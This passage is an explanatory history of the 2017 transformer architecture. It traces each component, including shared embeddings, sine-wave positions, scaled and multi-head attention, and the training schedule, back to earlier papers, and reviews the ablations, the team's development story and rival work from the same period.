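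For ordinary sentences, self-attention therefore helps mainly by removing the 50 sequential steps of recurrence and connecting any two tokens directly. Convolutions had already removed the sequential steps, so the main gain over ConvS2S was the shorter path between tokens.

### What was still untried

At the end of May 2017, a researcher could have built a rough transformer from ConvS2S, whose code was public, by replacing the convolutions in its encoder and decoder with the intra-sentence attention of Parikh and colleagues. ConvS2S already had position vectors, residual connections, a masked decoder and dot-product attention to the encoder in every decoder layer. The rough transformer would still have lacked separate queries and keys, multiple heads and scaling of the attention scores.

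The main reasons for trying this were also in print. Kalchbrenner and colleagues had argued for parallel computation and short paths, Parikh and colleagues had pointed out that self-attention runs in parallel, and Gehring and colleagues had measured how much attention slowed training and found the effect small. But there were also published reasons for doubt. Bradbury and colleagues thought long-distance context required recurrence, and Daniluk and colleagues had found that attention added little beyond the last few words. ConvS2S had been public for only about a month when the transformer appeared, so other groups had almost no time to modify it.

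No published translation system yet relied on self-attention alone to move information between the positions of a sentence. Parikh and colleagues had used a single self-attention layer to sort pairs of short sentences into three classes. Nobody had published a deep stack of such layers without recurrence, or used masked self-attention to generate a translation. It was also unclear how much detail would survive repeated averaging by attention layers. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged that averaging reduces the effective resolution of the representation, and used multiple heads to counteract this.

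## The architecture published in June 2017 and where each part came from

Vaswani and colleagues filled this gap with six self-attention layers in the encoder and six in the decoder. Most of the parts they put around the attention came from papers of the previous three years. Following the word "bank" in "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river" through the base English–German model shows how these parts work together.

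### From a word to a vector

The model looks up "bank" in a table with about 37,000 rows of 512 numbers. The same table supplies the vectors for the German words in the decoder, and the model uses it again after the last layer to score every candidate for the next word. One table works for both languages because they share a vocabulary of word pieces.

Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, had already proposed this sharing under the name three-way weight tying. It cut a recurrent English–German model from 165 to 79 million parameters, and BLEU on the test set rose from 16.79 to 17.15. Sharing may also help with rare words. Each training step changes every row of an output table, because every word gets a probability, but in a separate input table it changes only the rows for words the model has just read. In the base transformer, the shared table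 holds 19 million of the 65 million parameters, and three separate tables would have brought the total to about 103 million. Sharing saves a smaller proportion of the parameters in larger models. According to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026), separate tables are now more common in models with several billion parameters.

The model then multiplies the row for "bank" by √512, about 22.6, and adds the positional encoding, another vector of 512 numbers:

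PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

Here pos is the position, counted from zero, and i runs from 0 to 255. Each i gives a sine and a cosine, which together act like a clock hand that turns as pos increases. The fastest hand completes a turn about every six tokens and the slowest about every 60,000. "Bank" is at position 4, so its encoding starts with sin 4 = −0.76 and cos 4 = −0.65 and ends with about 0.0004 and 1.

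"River" comes four positions later. A move of four positions turns each hand by its own fixed angle, wherever in the sentence the move starts, so one fixed matrix converts the encoding of any position into the encoding four positions later. Vaswani and colleagues expected this to help the model attend by relative position. They also thought sine waves might let it handle sentences longer than any in the training data, which learned position vectors cannot cover.

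"Attention Is All You Need" gives no reason for multiplying the word embeddings by 22.6. The scaling may be meant to keep the positional encoding from overwhelming the word embedding when the two are added. Each encoding consists of 256 sine and cosine pairs, and the squares in each pair add up to one, so every encoding has a length of 16. A word embedding of length 1 would be very small by comparison.

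### Scaled dot-product attention

An attention head multiplies the vector for "bank" by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. It does the same for the other eight words. With the queries as the rows of a matrix Q, the keys as the rows of K and the values as the rows of V, the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QK^T / √d_k) V

where d_k is the length of a key, here 64. QK^T is a table of nine rows and nine columns. The row for "bank" holds its scores against all nine words, and the softmax turns each row into weights.

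Apart from the division by √d_k, this is ordinary dot-product attention. To explain the division, Vaswani and colleagues assumed that the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each product of two entries then has variance 1, so with d_k = 64 the sum of the products has variance 64 and standard deviation 8. Two scores could therefore easily be 8 and 0, and a softmax would give them weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003. Dividing by √64 = 8 changes the scores to 1 and 0 and the weights to 0.73 and 0.27.

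Such extreme weights make the layer hard to train. With two scores, a weight w changes with its score at a rate of w(1 − w). This rate is 0.20 with scaling and 0.0003 without it, so scaling makes the training signal nearly 600 times as strong. The network could in principle get the same effect by learning a query matrix with entries an eighth as large, so the division only gives training a better starting point.

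Britz, Goldie and colleagues (2017) had published evidence of the problem three months earlier, in *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*. They used more than 250,000 GPU hours to test different settings of recurrent English–German models. They multiplied the encoder and decoder states, which they already called keys and queries, by separate learned matrices and tried different lengths for the resulting vectors. The table gives average BLEU over four runs.

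| Length of the vectors | Dot product | Additive score |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 22.03 | 22.23 |
| 256 | 22.33 | 22.33 |
| 512 | 21.78 | 22.47 |
| 1,024 | 18.22 | 22.10 |

The drop at 1,024 was too large to be chance, because the standard deviation across the four runs was only 0.03. But Britz and colleagues concluded that the length had "little effect" and that the additive score was slightly better. Vaswani and colleagues took the same results as a sign that long vectors produce scores too large for the softmax, and added the correction.

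At a length of 128, the two scoring rules were only 0.2 points apart, so the base transformer, with keys of 64 numbers, might have trained almost as well without the scaling factor. This is uncertain because the recurrent models had one attention operation while the transformer has 18, and the 2017 paper includes no run without scaling.

### Eight heads

Each layer runs eight heads side by side, every one with its own three matrices. It joins their outputs into a vector of 8 × 64 = 512 numbers and multiplies this by one more learned matrix:

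head_i = Attention(Q W_i^Q, K W_i^K, V W_i^V)

MultiHead(Q, K, V) = Concat(head_1, …, head_8) W^O

In this formula Q, K and V are the vectors before the projections, and in self-attention all three are the same. Because each head uses short vectors, eight heads need about as much arithmetic as one full-width head. Scoring nine words against each other takes 9 × 9 × 512 = 41,472 multiplications with one full-width head and 8 × 9 × 9 × 64 = 41,472 with eight narrow ones.

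The transformer uses multiple attention heads because a single head averages information from different words. If a head in the first layer gives half its weight to "dog" and half to "man", it returns the same average whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog. This happens even with positional encodings, because the sum doesn't preserve which encoding belonged to which word. Two heads can process the two words separately and put the results in different parts of the output.

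Uszkoreit gave an example from the English–French model with two sentences, one where "it" refers to an animal and one where "it" refers to a street. One of the eight heads shifted its weight to the right noun in each sentence. The correct French pronoun depends on which noun is meant because the two have different genders, and Google Translate at the time did not get both sentences right. Because the example was hand-picked, it shows that a head can learn to do this, but not how often heads do.

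### The rest of the encoder layer

The attention output for "bank" goes through two more steps, which the model repeats after every other component:

LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x))

Sublayer stands for either the attention or the small network that follows it. Adding x is the residual connection, which He and colleagues introduced for image recognition in 2015. Layer normalisation, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton published in 2016, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the result by their standard deviation, so (1, 3, 5, 7) becomes (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). It then rescales and shifts each entry using learned numbers.

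Britz and colleagues had run into the difficulty these steps address. Their eight-layer recurrent decoder failed completely without residual connections, scoring 1.42 BLEU. Ordinary residual connections raised this to 16.99, still almost five points below a two-layer decoder. Only one in four runs of the deep encoders with residual connections converged. They suggested a better-tuned optimiser or some form of normalisation, and the transformer has both.

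The last component of the layer is a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately:

FFN(x) = max(0, x W_1 + b_1) W_2 + b_2

The feed-forward network expands the vector's 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and reduces the result back to 512. Attention has already mixed information from "river" into the vector for "bank", so the network can work on the combination. Its output becomes the input to the second layer.

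*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, January 2017) had already used networks of exactly these dimensions. It described a mixture of experts, a layer with many small networks and a gate that picks a few of them for each token. In the paper's translation model, each expert expanded 512 numbers to 2,048, set negative values to zero and reduced the result to 512 numbers. A residual connection surrounded the layer. The transformer keeps one such network and uses it for every token. Noam Shazeer co-wrote both papers.

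One baseline in that earlier work is even closer. To separate the effect of the experts from the effect of extra computation, Shazeer and colleagues trained a language model with a single wide network between two LSTM layers. Its perplexity on a large collection of news sentences was 46.1. A model with two more LSTM layers in place of the network scored 46.0 with the same amount of computation. A network that processed each position separately could therefore replace half of a four-layer recurrent stack with almost no loss, as long as the other layers moved information between positions, as attention does in the transformer.

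### The decoder

Suppose the German translation begins "Ich kam am Ufer an", where "Ufer" means the bank of a river. During training the decoder receives the correct translation shifted by one place, so the position that holds "am" has to predict "Ufer". To keep the decoder's self-attention from using the answer, a mask sets all scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them a weight of zero. If the scores are 2, 1 and 3 and the third belongs to a later word, the weights are 0.73, 0.27 and 0. Without the mask they would be 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67.

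The decoder then attends to the source sentence. The query comes from the vector for "am", and the keys and values come from the encoder's final output. The decoder can therefore put most of its weight on "bank", whose vector also reflects "river". A feed-forward network follows, and each of the three components has its own residual connection and normalisation. After six layers, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with each of the 37,000 rows of the shared table. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and "Ufer" should get a high one.

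Britz and colleagues had published a result that counted against removing recurrence from the decoder. They suspected that a decoder with attention would not need the gates that help an LSTM or similar network retain information. When they replaced the gated decoder with a simple recurrent one, BLEU fell from 21.78 to 15.38. They concluded that the decoder probably carries information from step to step and doesn't rely on attention alone. But attention in their model covered only the source sentence. They did not test masked self-attention, which gives the decoder access to its own earlier words.

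### The training procedure

The optimiser, called Adam, adjusts the parameters after each batch of about 25,000 source and 25,000 target tokens. The size of the adjustments follows a schedule:

rate = 512^(−0.5) × min(step^(−0.5), step × 4000^(−1.5))

The learning rate rises linearly for 4,000 steps, to about 0.0007, and then falls in proportion to the inverse square root of the step number, to 0.00014 at step 100,000. Shazeer and colleagues had used nearly the same schedule for their language models, with 1,000 steps of warm-up. For translation, they raised the rate for 2,000 steps and held it constant for 8,000 before lowering it.

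Two measures keep the model from fitting the training data too closely. Dropout sets a random 10 per cent of the numbers to zero at several points in the network. Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the correct word from 100 per cent to roughly 90 and spreads the rest over the vocabulary. Both came from earlier papers that Vaswani and colleagues cited.

### Borrowed parts and new ones

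The last column of the table shows whether the 2017 paper cites the earlier work as a source for that particular part.

| Part | Earlier source | Change in the transformer | Cited for this part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | Cho and colleagues; Sutskever and colleagues | No recurrence in either | Yes |
| Shared embedding table | Press and Wolf | Rows multiplied by √512 | Yes |
| Adding position vectors | Gehring and colleagues | Sine waves instead of learned vectors | Yes |
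| Self-attention without recurrence | Parikh and colleagues | Stacked in layers and used to generate text | Yes |
| Dot-product scores | Luong and colleagues | Divided by √d_k | No, only for other work |
| Separate matrices for queries and keys | Britz and colleagues | Used within one sentence | No, only for other work |
| Separate matrices for keys and values | Sukhbaatar and colleagues | New keys and values in every layer, computed from the layer below | No, only for other work |
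| Several sets of attention weights | Lin and colleagues | Each head has its own queries, keys and values | No, only for other work |
| Residual connections | He and colleagues | Placed around each component | Yes |
| Layer normalisation | Ba, Kiros and Hinton | Placed after each addition | Yes |
| Feed-forward network | Shazeer and colleagues | One network for all tokens, with no gate | No, only for other work |
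| Mask in the decoder | Kalchbrenner and colleagues; Gehring and colleagues | Applied to attention scores | No, only for other work |
| Attention to the encoder in every decoder layer | Gehring and colleagues | Several heads | Yes |
| Warm-up and decay of the learning rate | Shazeer and colleagues | Different length of warm-up | No, only for other work |
| Scaling factor | None cited | New | – |
| Sine-wave positions | None cited | New | – |

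The missing citations are weak evidence of where the team got its ideas. Dot-product attention was common enough by 2017 to need no reference, and Shazeer knew his own work on experts whether or not the paper cited it. Another detail in his earlier paper also suggests a connection to the transformer. Google's 2016 translation system used an additive attention score. Shazeer and colleagues replaced the addition with multiplication to use fast matrix multiplication, and found little difference in quality. Without its tanh functions, their formula is a dot product between a transformed query and a transformed key.

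Little of the transformer was new. The scaling factor is one division, and the sine waves are two lines of code. Giving every head its own short queries, keys and values is a more substantial change, but it extends a method that Lin and colleagues had published in March. Nearly all the rest had appeared in public papers by May 2017. Judged by whether its parts already existed, the transformer therefore looks much more like a recombination than a leap. The largest novelty was the arrangement, which used self-attention where every earlier translation system had used recurrence or convolution.

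### Translation and parsing results

Vaswani and colleagues trained the base model for 100,000 steps, which took 12 hours on eight GPUs. They trained a larger version for 300,000 steps, which took 3.5 days. This "big" model has vectors of 1,024 numbers, 16 heads and 213 million parameters. The table gives their comparison with the strongest rivals and shows training compute in units of 10^18 FLOPs.

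| Model | English–German BLEU | Cost | English–French BLEU | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 23 | 39.92 | 140 |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 9.6 | 40.46 | 150 |
| Mixture of experts | 26.03 | 20 | 40.56 | 120 |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.36 | 77 | 41.29 | 1,200 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 23 | 41.0 or 41.8 | 23 |

The base model's English–German result is the most impressive. It beat ConvS2S by two BLEU points with about a third of the training compute. The big model gained another point, but it needed as much compute as Google's recurrent system and slightly more than the mixture of experts. Only the ensembles and the English–French models needed much more.

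On English–French the base model scored lower than every rival in the table, 2.4 points below ConvS2S, but its training used less than a thirtieth of the computation of any of them. In 100,000 steps the model processes about 2.5 billion target tokens. If a sentence averages 30 tokens, that is around 18 passes through the 4.5 million English–German pairs but little more than two through the 36 million English–French pairs. Short training may therefore explain much of the deficit, and 65 million parameters may also have been too few for so much data.

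The published English–French scores for the big model are inconsistent. The final version of the paper gives 41.8 in the abstract and results table but 41.0 in the text. The conference version gives 41.0 throughout, while a separate abstract in the online proceedings still gives 41.1, along with 27.5 for English–German. A score of 41.8 beats the ConvS2S ensemble, while 41.0 falls just short of it, but both are higher than any earlier single model's score.

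The estimates of training computation are also less precise than they look, because they rest on assumed chip speeds. For the K40, the chip used for the mixture-of-experts model, Vaswani and colleagues assumed 3.7 trillion operations per second. Shazeer and colleagues had measured between 0.3 and 1.6 trillion on that chip when training language models. The assumed speeds for the other chips may also be too high. The estimates are better read as chip time adjusted for how powerful each chip is.

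The longer version of the paper also reports results on English constituency parsing, in which a system breaks a sentence into nested phrases. Parsers are scored by F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the system finds. A four-layer transformer trained on only 40,000 sentences scored 91.3. Among earlier systems trained on the same data, a recurrent encoder–decoder had scored 88.3 and the best specialised parser 91.7. With about 17 million additional sentences, labelled by other parsers, the transformer reached 92.7 and the recurrent model 92.1. The team had tried only a few settings for this task, so the design was evidently not tuned to translation alone. Its advantage over the recurrent model was larger with the small training set, which is a little surprising for a design with fewer built-in assumptions about order.

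### What the variations tested

Vaswani and colleagues also measured how changes to the base model affected its scores on a separate set of English–German sentences. These scores are lower than the test scores above, partly because the test scores came from averaging the last few saved versions of each model.

| Change to the base model | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 4.92 |
| 1 head | 24.9 | 5.29 |
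| 4 heads | 25.5 | 5.00 |
| 16 heads | 25.8 | 4.91 |
| 32 heads | 25.4 | 5.01 |
| Keys of 16 numbers instead of 64 | 25.1 | 5.16 |
| 2 layers instead of 6 | 23.7 | 6.11 |
| 4 layers | 25.3 | 5.19 |
| 8 layers | 25.5 | 4.88 |
| Feed-forward width 1,024 instead of 2,048 | 25.4 | 5.12 |
| Feed-forward width 4,096 | 26.2 | 4.75 |
| No dropout | 24.6 | 5.77 |
| No label smoothing | 25.3 | 4.67 |
| Learned position vectors | 25.7 | 4.92 |

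The paper does not report how much scores varied between repeated runs. Britz and colleagues, who used the same test sentences, mostly found standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.3 for recurrent models that trained properly. By that standard, differences of a few tenths in the table mean little.

Using a single head lowers the score by 0.9 points, which is probably a real loss. Leaving out dropout, a standard technique unrelated to attention, lowers it more. If the test score had also fallen by 0.9 points, a one-head transformer would have reached 26.4, level with the best earlier ensemble. Multiple heads therefore improved the design, but the main result did not depend on them. The sine waves mattered even less, since learned vectors like those of ConvS2S worked practically as well. The table has no row for the third new part, the scaling factor.

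An appendix in one version of the paper describes replacing the feed-forward networks with attention over learned keys and values that stay the same for every sentence. Vaswani and colleagues tried this because the two formulas have the same form. Without its constants, the feed-forward network is max(0, x W_1) W_2, and attention is softmax(q K^T) V, so W_1 and W_2 are in the place of the keys and values. Two versions of the modified model scored 25.5 and 25.9, against 25.8 for the base model, but they took 16 hours to train instead of 12, and the team kept the feed-forward networks.

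Vaswani and colleagues also did not report a run without residual connections, layer normalisation, warm-up or any information about position. They reported no run without either the feed-forward networks or an equivalent replacement, and no run of the base model with separate embedding tables. A reader in 2017 therefore could not have told which of these parts the design needed.

The most important omission from the 2017 experiments is a recurrent or convolutional model trained in exactly the same way as the transformer. The nearest substitute is the baseline of Britz and colleagues, which had 66 million parameters, almost the same as the base transformer, and a vocabulary of about the same size. It scored 21.78 on the sentences used to test the transformer's variations, four points below the base transformer and two below the two-layer version. But it also had a constant learning rate and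 fewer layers than the full transformer, and its description does not mention label smoothing or a shared embedding table. These differences must account for some of the four points, and the 2017 experiments cannot show how much is due to them and how much to self-attention.

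## How the team found it and who else was close, 2014–2017

Jakob Uszkoreit was already pursuing the idea of replacing recurrence with self-attention around 2014. A self-attention model first beat the best recurrent translation systems in the spring of 2017, after seven other people had joined the work. The published scores reflect both the decision to replace recurrence and the work of making the replacement perform well, and this history helps to separate them.

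### An idea that few colleagues wanted to pursue

Uszkoreit started at Google in machine translation and moved in 2012 to a team building a system to answer questions on the search page. Recurrent networks soon became the standard tool for such work, but they processed text one word at a time, and he thought of the available fixes as "Band-Aids". He suspected that a network could rely entirely on self-attention and that this would suit chips built for parallel computation. In an Ars Technica interview, which *While Google Slept* (2024) reproduces in part, he described the proposal as more efficient "and, as a result, also more effective". He thus expected the gain in quality to come from speed, presumably because a faster model can learn from more text in the same time.

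The first published test was the 2016 model that compared pairs of short sentences without a recurrent network. Uszkoreit wanted to go on to larger tasks, but the other researchers preferred to use the model in Google's search engine and, later, its advertising. They had a small model that worked, and the next step was risky, so their preference may not mean they thought the larger idea was wrong.

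Uszkoreit found support from people who had their own reasons to be interested. Illia Polosukhin also worked on answering search questions, which a system must do in milliseconds, and Uszkoreit suggested self-attention to him over lunch in 2016. Ashish Vaswani, a translation specialist in Google's deep-learning group, Google Brain, was looking for a big project. The three wrote a design document called "Transformers: Iterative Self-Attention and Processing for Various Tasks".

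According to *Lessons from Ashish Vaswani*, which summarises a lecture Vaswani gave at Stanford, the team originally hoped to produce all the words of a translation in parallel and then refine them over several passes. This proved difficult, so they kept the parallel processing of the input but went back to generating one word at a time. The original Neural GPU had also translated badly when it chose each word without regard to the others. In 2017 the team therefore confirmed only part of their original hypothesis, that they could remove recurrence from the network. Vaswani and colleagues still listed less sequential generation among their goals for future research.

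### Who contributed what

The team explained in a footnote to the paper who did what, and stated that all eight contributed equally and are listed in random order.

| Person | Contribution according to the footnote |
|---|---|
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and started the effort to test it |
| Ashish Vaswani | Designed and built the first models with Polosukhin, and took part in every aspect of the work |
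| Illia Polosukhin | Designed and built the first models with Vaswani |
| Noam Shazeer | Proposed scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and the sine-wave positions |
| Niki Parmar | Designed, built, tuned and evaluated "countless model variants" |
| Llion Jones | Tried new variants, and was responsible for the first codebase, efficient inference and visualisations |
| Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez | Designed and built much of tensor2tensor, the software library that replaced the first codebase |

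Shazeer, who joined late, contributed all three of the design's new components. Uszkoreit had decided years earlier to build the whole network from self-attention. Someone could therefore have had this central idea without any of the new components, as Uszkoreit, Vaswani and Polosukhin apparently did.

### A plateau at the level of the LSTM

Polosukhin left Google in early 2017 to start a company. By then Parmar and Jones were joining the team, and so were Kaiser and Gomez. Kaiser and Gomez had been working on a related problem and decided to merge the two projects. The team built a self-attention model for translation, which soon did about as well as the best LSTM-based models. But according to Uszkoreit "it wasn't better", and progress stalled.

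Shazeer, who had been at Google since 2000, then happened to walk past Kaiser's workspace while Vaswani and Parmar were discussing the idea. Chance affected who joined the team and when, but had much less to do with the hypothesis, which was about three years old and had already led to a working translator. The Financial Times' *Transformers* gives chance a larger role, presenting a hallway conversation in early 2017 as a moment of serendipity behind the AI revolution.

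Shazeer objected to LSTMs because they make poor use of modern chips, as he explained in *AI Transformed*, an interview with The Batch. These chips do arithmetic much faster than they move data. When a chip multiplies a single vector by a matrix of weights, it spends about 99 per cent of the time reading the matrix from memory. If the matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the chip reads a million weights for one word and uses each of them once. With 50 words ready, it can use each weight 50 times per read. For the matrix that updates its state, a recurrent network has to take those words from 50 different sentences, and storing all their intermediate results limits the size of the model and the length of the text. Self-attention avoids this by processing 50 words from the same sentence together.

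Jones has made a similar point about the whole design, saying in a talk quoted in *Lessons from Llion Jones* that the team "literally designed the transformer to work as fast as possible" on the hardware of the time. This matters for the question of originality because researchers can calculate or measure speed on a given chip. They didn't need a new theory of language to see that self-attention would use a GPU well, although only an experiment could show how well it would translate text.

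Shazeer took the basic idea, wrote a new version of the code, and got much better results. Team members have since described this work with words like "magic" and "alchemy", which don't explain the improvement. The footnote is more specific, but it also credits Kaiser and Gomez's library with "greatly improving results", so the cause remains unclear. The paper's experiments suggest that Shazeer's three components were only part of the explanation. Using multiple heads improved the score less than dropout did, though dropout was an old technique, and the sine waves made almost no difference. The scaling factor may have mattered more if the early models used longer keys. Much of the improvement probably came from many smaller choices about training and implementation.

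Uszkoreit has said that mechanisms like self-attention need very careful implementation by experienced "magicians" before they "even show any signs of life". The team's history does not quite fit this, because their model had already matched strong LSTM systems before Shazeer arrived. Skilled implementation turned an interesting alternative into a record-setting model, but the earlier result alone would have given a researcher good reason to continue.

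### Trial and error before the deadline

The team was aiming for the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS), whose deadline was 19 May 2017. Gomez remembers trying "every possible combination of tricks and modules", removing some and replacing others. Some strange results turned out to come from programming errors, including a faulty mask. This kind of error is especially misleading because if the decoder can see the next word during training, it can copy that word and appear to learn very well, but it has nothing to copy when it translates a new sentence.

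The team also removed parts of the model to find out which ones mattered. At a 2024 panel reported by NVIDIA, Jones recalled that they expected the model to get worse, but "to our surprise it started getting better". The final design was therefore simple partly because of testing. Some earlier parts had harmed the model, and the team had not been able to rule them out in advance from Uszkoreit's original argument or Shazeer's experience.

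As a rough guide to the scale of this search, one machine with eight GPUs could have trained the base model 276 times in the 138 days from the start of 2017 to the deadline. The actual number of runs could be quite different, because the team may have used several machines, and it also trained larger models and presumably stopped many runs early. But a large company could afford a few hundred full runs.

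A search could still have failed because of the training procedure. One peer reviewer of Vaswani and colleagues' paper spent a long time reimplementing the model and had to get many settings from the code because the paper did not list them. The reviewer found that the learning-rate schedule "seems to really matter". Plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest way to adjust a network's weights, worked for LSTMs but appeared to fail for the transformer. Anyone who put the new architecture into an existing program for training LSTMs might have concluded that self-attention did not work.

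Parmar recalls that the English–French results arrived about five minutes before the team submitted the paper. This may help explain why later versions report different English–French scores.

### Doubts inside and outside Google

Several people who understood the proposal doubted it would work. Uszkoreit remembers colleagues raising their eyebrows at a design that threw out the existing architectures. His father, Hans, a well-known computational linguist, disagreed with the idea at the dinner table. Mat Kelcey, a Google colleague who had first told Jones about self-attention, was "not sure that's going to work" when Jones later described the transformer project to him. Kelcey now calls this the biggest incorrect prediction of his life.

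Kelcey's doubt is the most informative of these because Kelcey already knew about self-attention, and evidently that was not enough to make an all-attention translator look promising. But none of these accounts includes a detailed technical argument against such a model, and people tend to remember the doubts that turned out to be wrong.

After publication, much of the scepticism was about the transformer's importance, not its results. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former language researchers about the period. Ellie Pavlick, now at Brown University, remembered Uszkoreit telling a workshop that the model used no insights from language, and the audience concluding that it was "all just hacks". Thomas McCoy's research team considered looking into transformers that summer but dismissed them as "a flash in the pan". Ray Mooney, who ran a reading group at the University of Texas,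 thought the paper was fairly interesting but not an immediate breakthrough, and he still considers the transformer conceptually the wrong model of language. Nazneen Rajani, a doctoral student in the same reading group, thought the paper looked like a turning point.

People who judged the transformer as a translation tool were easier to convince. Sasha Rush, who was working on an open-source translation library, said in Stanford's *Podcast episode* that it was "obviously useful right away". Much of the disagreement came from people judging different things. A linguist could accept the BLEU scores and still see nothing of lasting interest in the design. In 2017 there was also little evidence of how transformers would perform with far more data and computing power.

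Parmar remembers one peer review as positive, one as extremely positive and one as merely "OK", and none of the three published reviews is hostile. The first reviewer called the paper a clear accept and "already the talk of the community", with many people trying to reproduce the results. The second asked for a proper definition of multi-head attention, significance tests for the variations, and a separate evaluation on long sentences to support the argument about short paths. The last request was a good one, because the paper reports only overall translation scores and doesn't show that the model's advantage grew with the distance between words. The third review was short and favourable.

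### Who else was close

Two of the researchers whose work was closest to the transformer had ties to the team that built it, so the closest outside group was the one at Facebook that built ConvS2S. Kaiser, whose Extended Neural GPU had updated all positions in parallel, joined the transformer team. In the paper's acknowledgements, the team thanks Nal Kalchbrenner, who led the work on ByteNet, and Stephan Gouws for comments, corrections and "inspiration".

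Researchers in other fields were also building networks in which every item interacts with every other. In an introductory lecture on transformers, Beyer says that relational networks and "non-local" networks for computer vision "appeared almost at the same time". The dates and citations support this for only some of the work.

| Model | First public version | Relation to the transformer |
|---|---|---|
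| Relation network | 5 June 2017 | Public a week earlier; submitted to the same conference |
| Transformer | 12 June 2017 | – |
| VAIN | 19 June 2017 | Public a week later; submitted to the same conference |
| Graph attention network | 30 October 2017 | Cites the transformer and uses its multiple heads |
| Non-local network | 21 November 2017 | Cites the transformer and treats self-attention as a special case |

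The conference deadline is better evidence that the groups worked independently than the order in which the first three papers became public. The relation network and VAIN papers were due by 19 May, more than three weeks before Vaswani and colleagues released theirs.

Adam Santoro and colleagues at DeepMind presented the relation network in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*. It answers questions such as whether two objects in a picture have the same shape. A small network g processes every pair of objects o_i and o_j, and a second network f turns the total into an answer:

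answer = f(g(o_1, o_1) + g(o_1, o_2) + … + g(o_n, o_n))

The relation network runs a function g on every pair of objects, so 50 objects require 2,500 runs. Like self-attention, it connects any two objects directly, but it has no softmax and adds the results for all pairs into a single vector. Because it doesn't produce a new vector for each object, a second layer of the same kind can't be stacked on top. To turn it into self-attention, a researcher would have had to keep a separate total for each object and replace g with a weighted value. These changes to the formula are small, but they serve a different purpose, because the relation network was designed to give only one answer about the whole scene.

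VAIN, by Yedid Hoshen at Facebook, was closer. It predicts the behaviour of several interacting agents, such as football players. Each agent i has a vector a_i for matching and a vector c_i to pass on, and it receives a weighted average of the other agents' c vectors. The weights come from a softmax over

score_ij = −|a_i − a_j|²

This is nearly the same as dot-product attention, as multiplying out the square shows:

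−|a_i − a_j|² = 2 a_i · a_j − |a_i|² − |a_j|²

The term |a_i|² is the same for every j, so it has no effect on the softmax. That leaves twice the dot product minus |a_j|², which penalizes long vectors. If all the matching vectors had the same length, this penalty would cancel too. VAIN is therefore a form of self-attention among agents, in which one vector serves as both query and key.

Hoshen's VAIN is good evidence that other groups could arrive at self-attention. Cheng and colleagues and Parikh and colleagues had already published versions of it in 2016, so self-attention was not the step still missing in 2017. VAIN did not generate text or need to represent word order, so it was not a test of whether a stack of self-attention layers could replace a recurrent translation model.

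The other two models came too late to count, since both groups could build on the transformer and said so. Petar Veličković and colleagues' *Graph Attention Networks* has each node of a network, such as a paper linked to others by citations, attend to its neighbours. Xiaolong Wang and colleagues' *Non-local Neural Networks* has each position in an image or video attend to all the others.

Non-local networks also have an older source, independent of the transformer. Lecture slides from Stanford (2019) list it as non-local means, a method for removing noise from images that Buades, Coll and Morel published in 2005. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of other pixels, giving the most weight to those whose surroundings look similar. This is in effect self-attention with a fixed measure of similarity and no training. Computer-vision researchers could have reached learned self-attention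 by this route, but Wang and colleagues already knew about the transformer, so their paper cannot show whether they would have done so without it.

None of these papers describes a translation model built only from stacked self-attention, and no first-hand account mentions another group building one. This is weak evidence that nobody else would have built one soon, because after 12 June 2017 a group partway through the work had little reason to finish and publish its own version.

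### Judgements of the transformer's originality

Bahdanau later called attention "a nearly obvious idea". The record supports this fairly well for attention itself, since Graves's handwriting window and the memory networks of 2014 used or approached similar mechanisms. But Bahdanau also admitted that he lacked the foresight to use attention as a network's core operation. Uszkoreit was considering that step at about the time Bahdanau's paper appeared, so it was within reach of a well-informed researcher in 2014. Most researchers, including some who knew attention best, did not pursue it.

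Andrej Karpathy, commenting on Bahdanau's account, described the team's work in the 2017 paper mainly as deleting everything except attention, and combining this with other ideas such as positional encodings, scaling and multiple heads. That description is accurate if the starting point is a model like that of Cheng and colleagues, which already had self-attention inside an LSTM. It fits Google's 2016 translation system less well, because removing the LSTMs from that system would leave an encoder in which words cannot exchange any information. The team therefore had to replace them with self-attention. Giving up recurrence was also not an easy choice, because other groups were still publishing reasons to keep it while the team was working.

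*You Could've Invented Transformers* (2025), an outline for a tutorial on the website of the writer Gwern, attributes the discovery to "a huge amount of trial-and-error" and proposes an easier, imaginary route. The route goes from counts of word sequences to convolutions, then to convolutions whose weights depend on the words, and finally to self-attention. The outline identifies the last step, using separate queries, keys and values, as the hardest. In reality, other researchers had already taken that step for the team. Translation models had attention from 2014, and memory networks had separate keys and values from 2015. The team did rely heavily on trial and error in the final months, but Uszkoreit chose self-attention for stated reasons, before there was a model to experiment on.

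The peer reviewers also differed on how novel the work was. One found none of the techniques "strikingly novel in themselves" but considered it a major achievement to combine them and get the details right. Another called the architecture entirely novel. Both can be right, since the architecture could be new even if its components were not. Shazeer describes finding new ideas as "mostly building on old ideas", and Uszkoreit considers it inaccurate to treat the paper as the start of something, because it came at the end of a long series of works.

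Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), two philosophers at the University of Cagliari, make the strongest claim for the transformer's novelty. In *The Transformer Paradigm*, they argue that it introduced a new principle of inference. An ordinary layer multiplies its input by weights fixed during training, while attention multiplies by keys and values that the network has just computed from the text. The text therefore helps determine how the network processes it.

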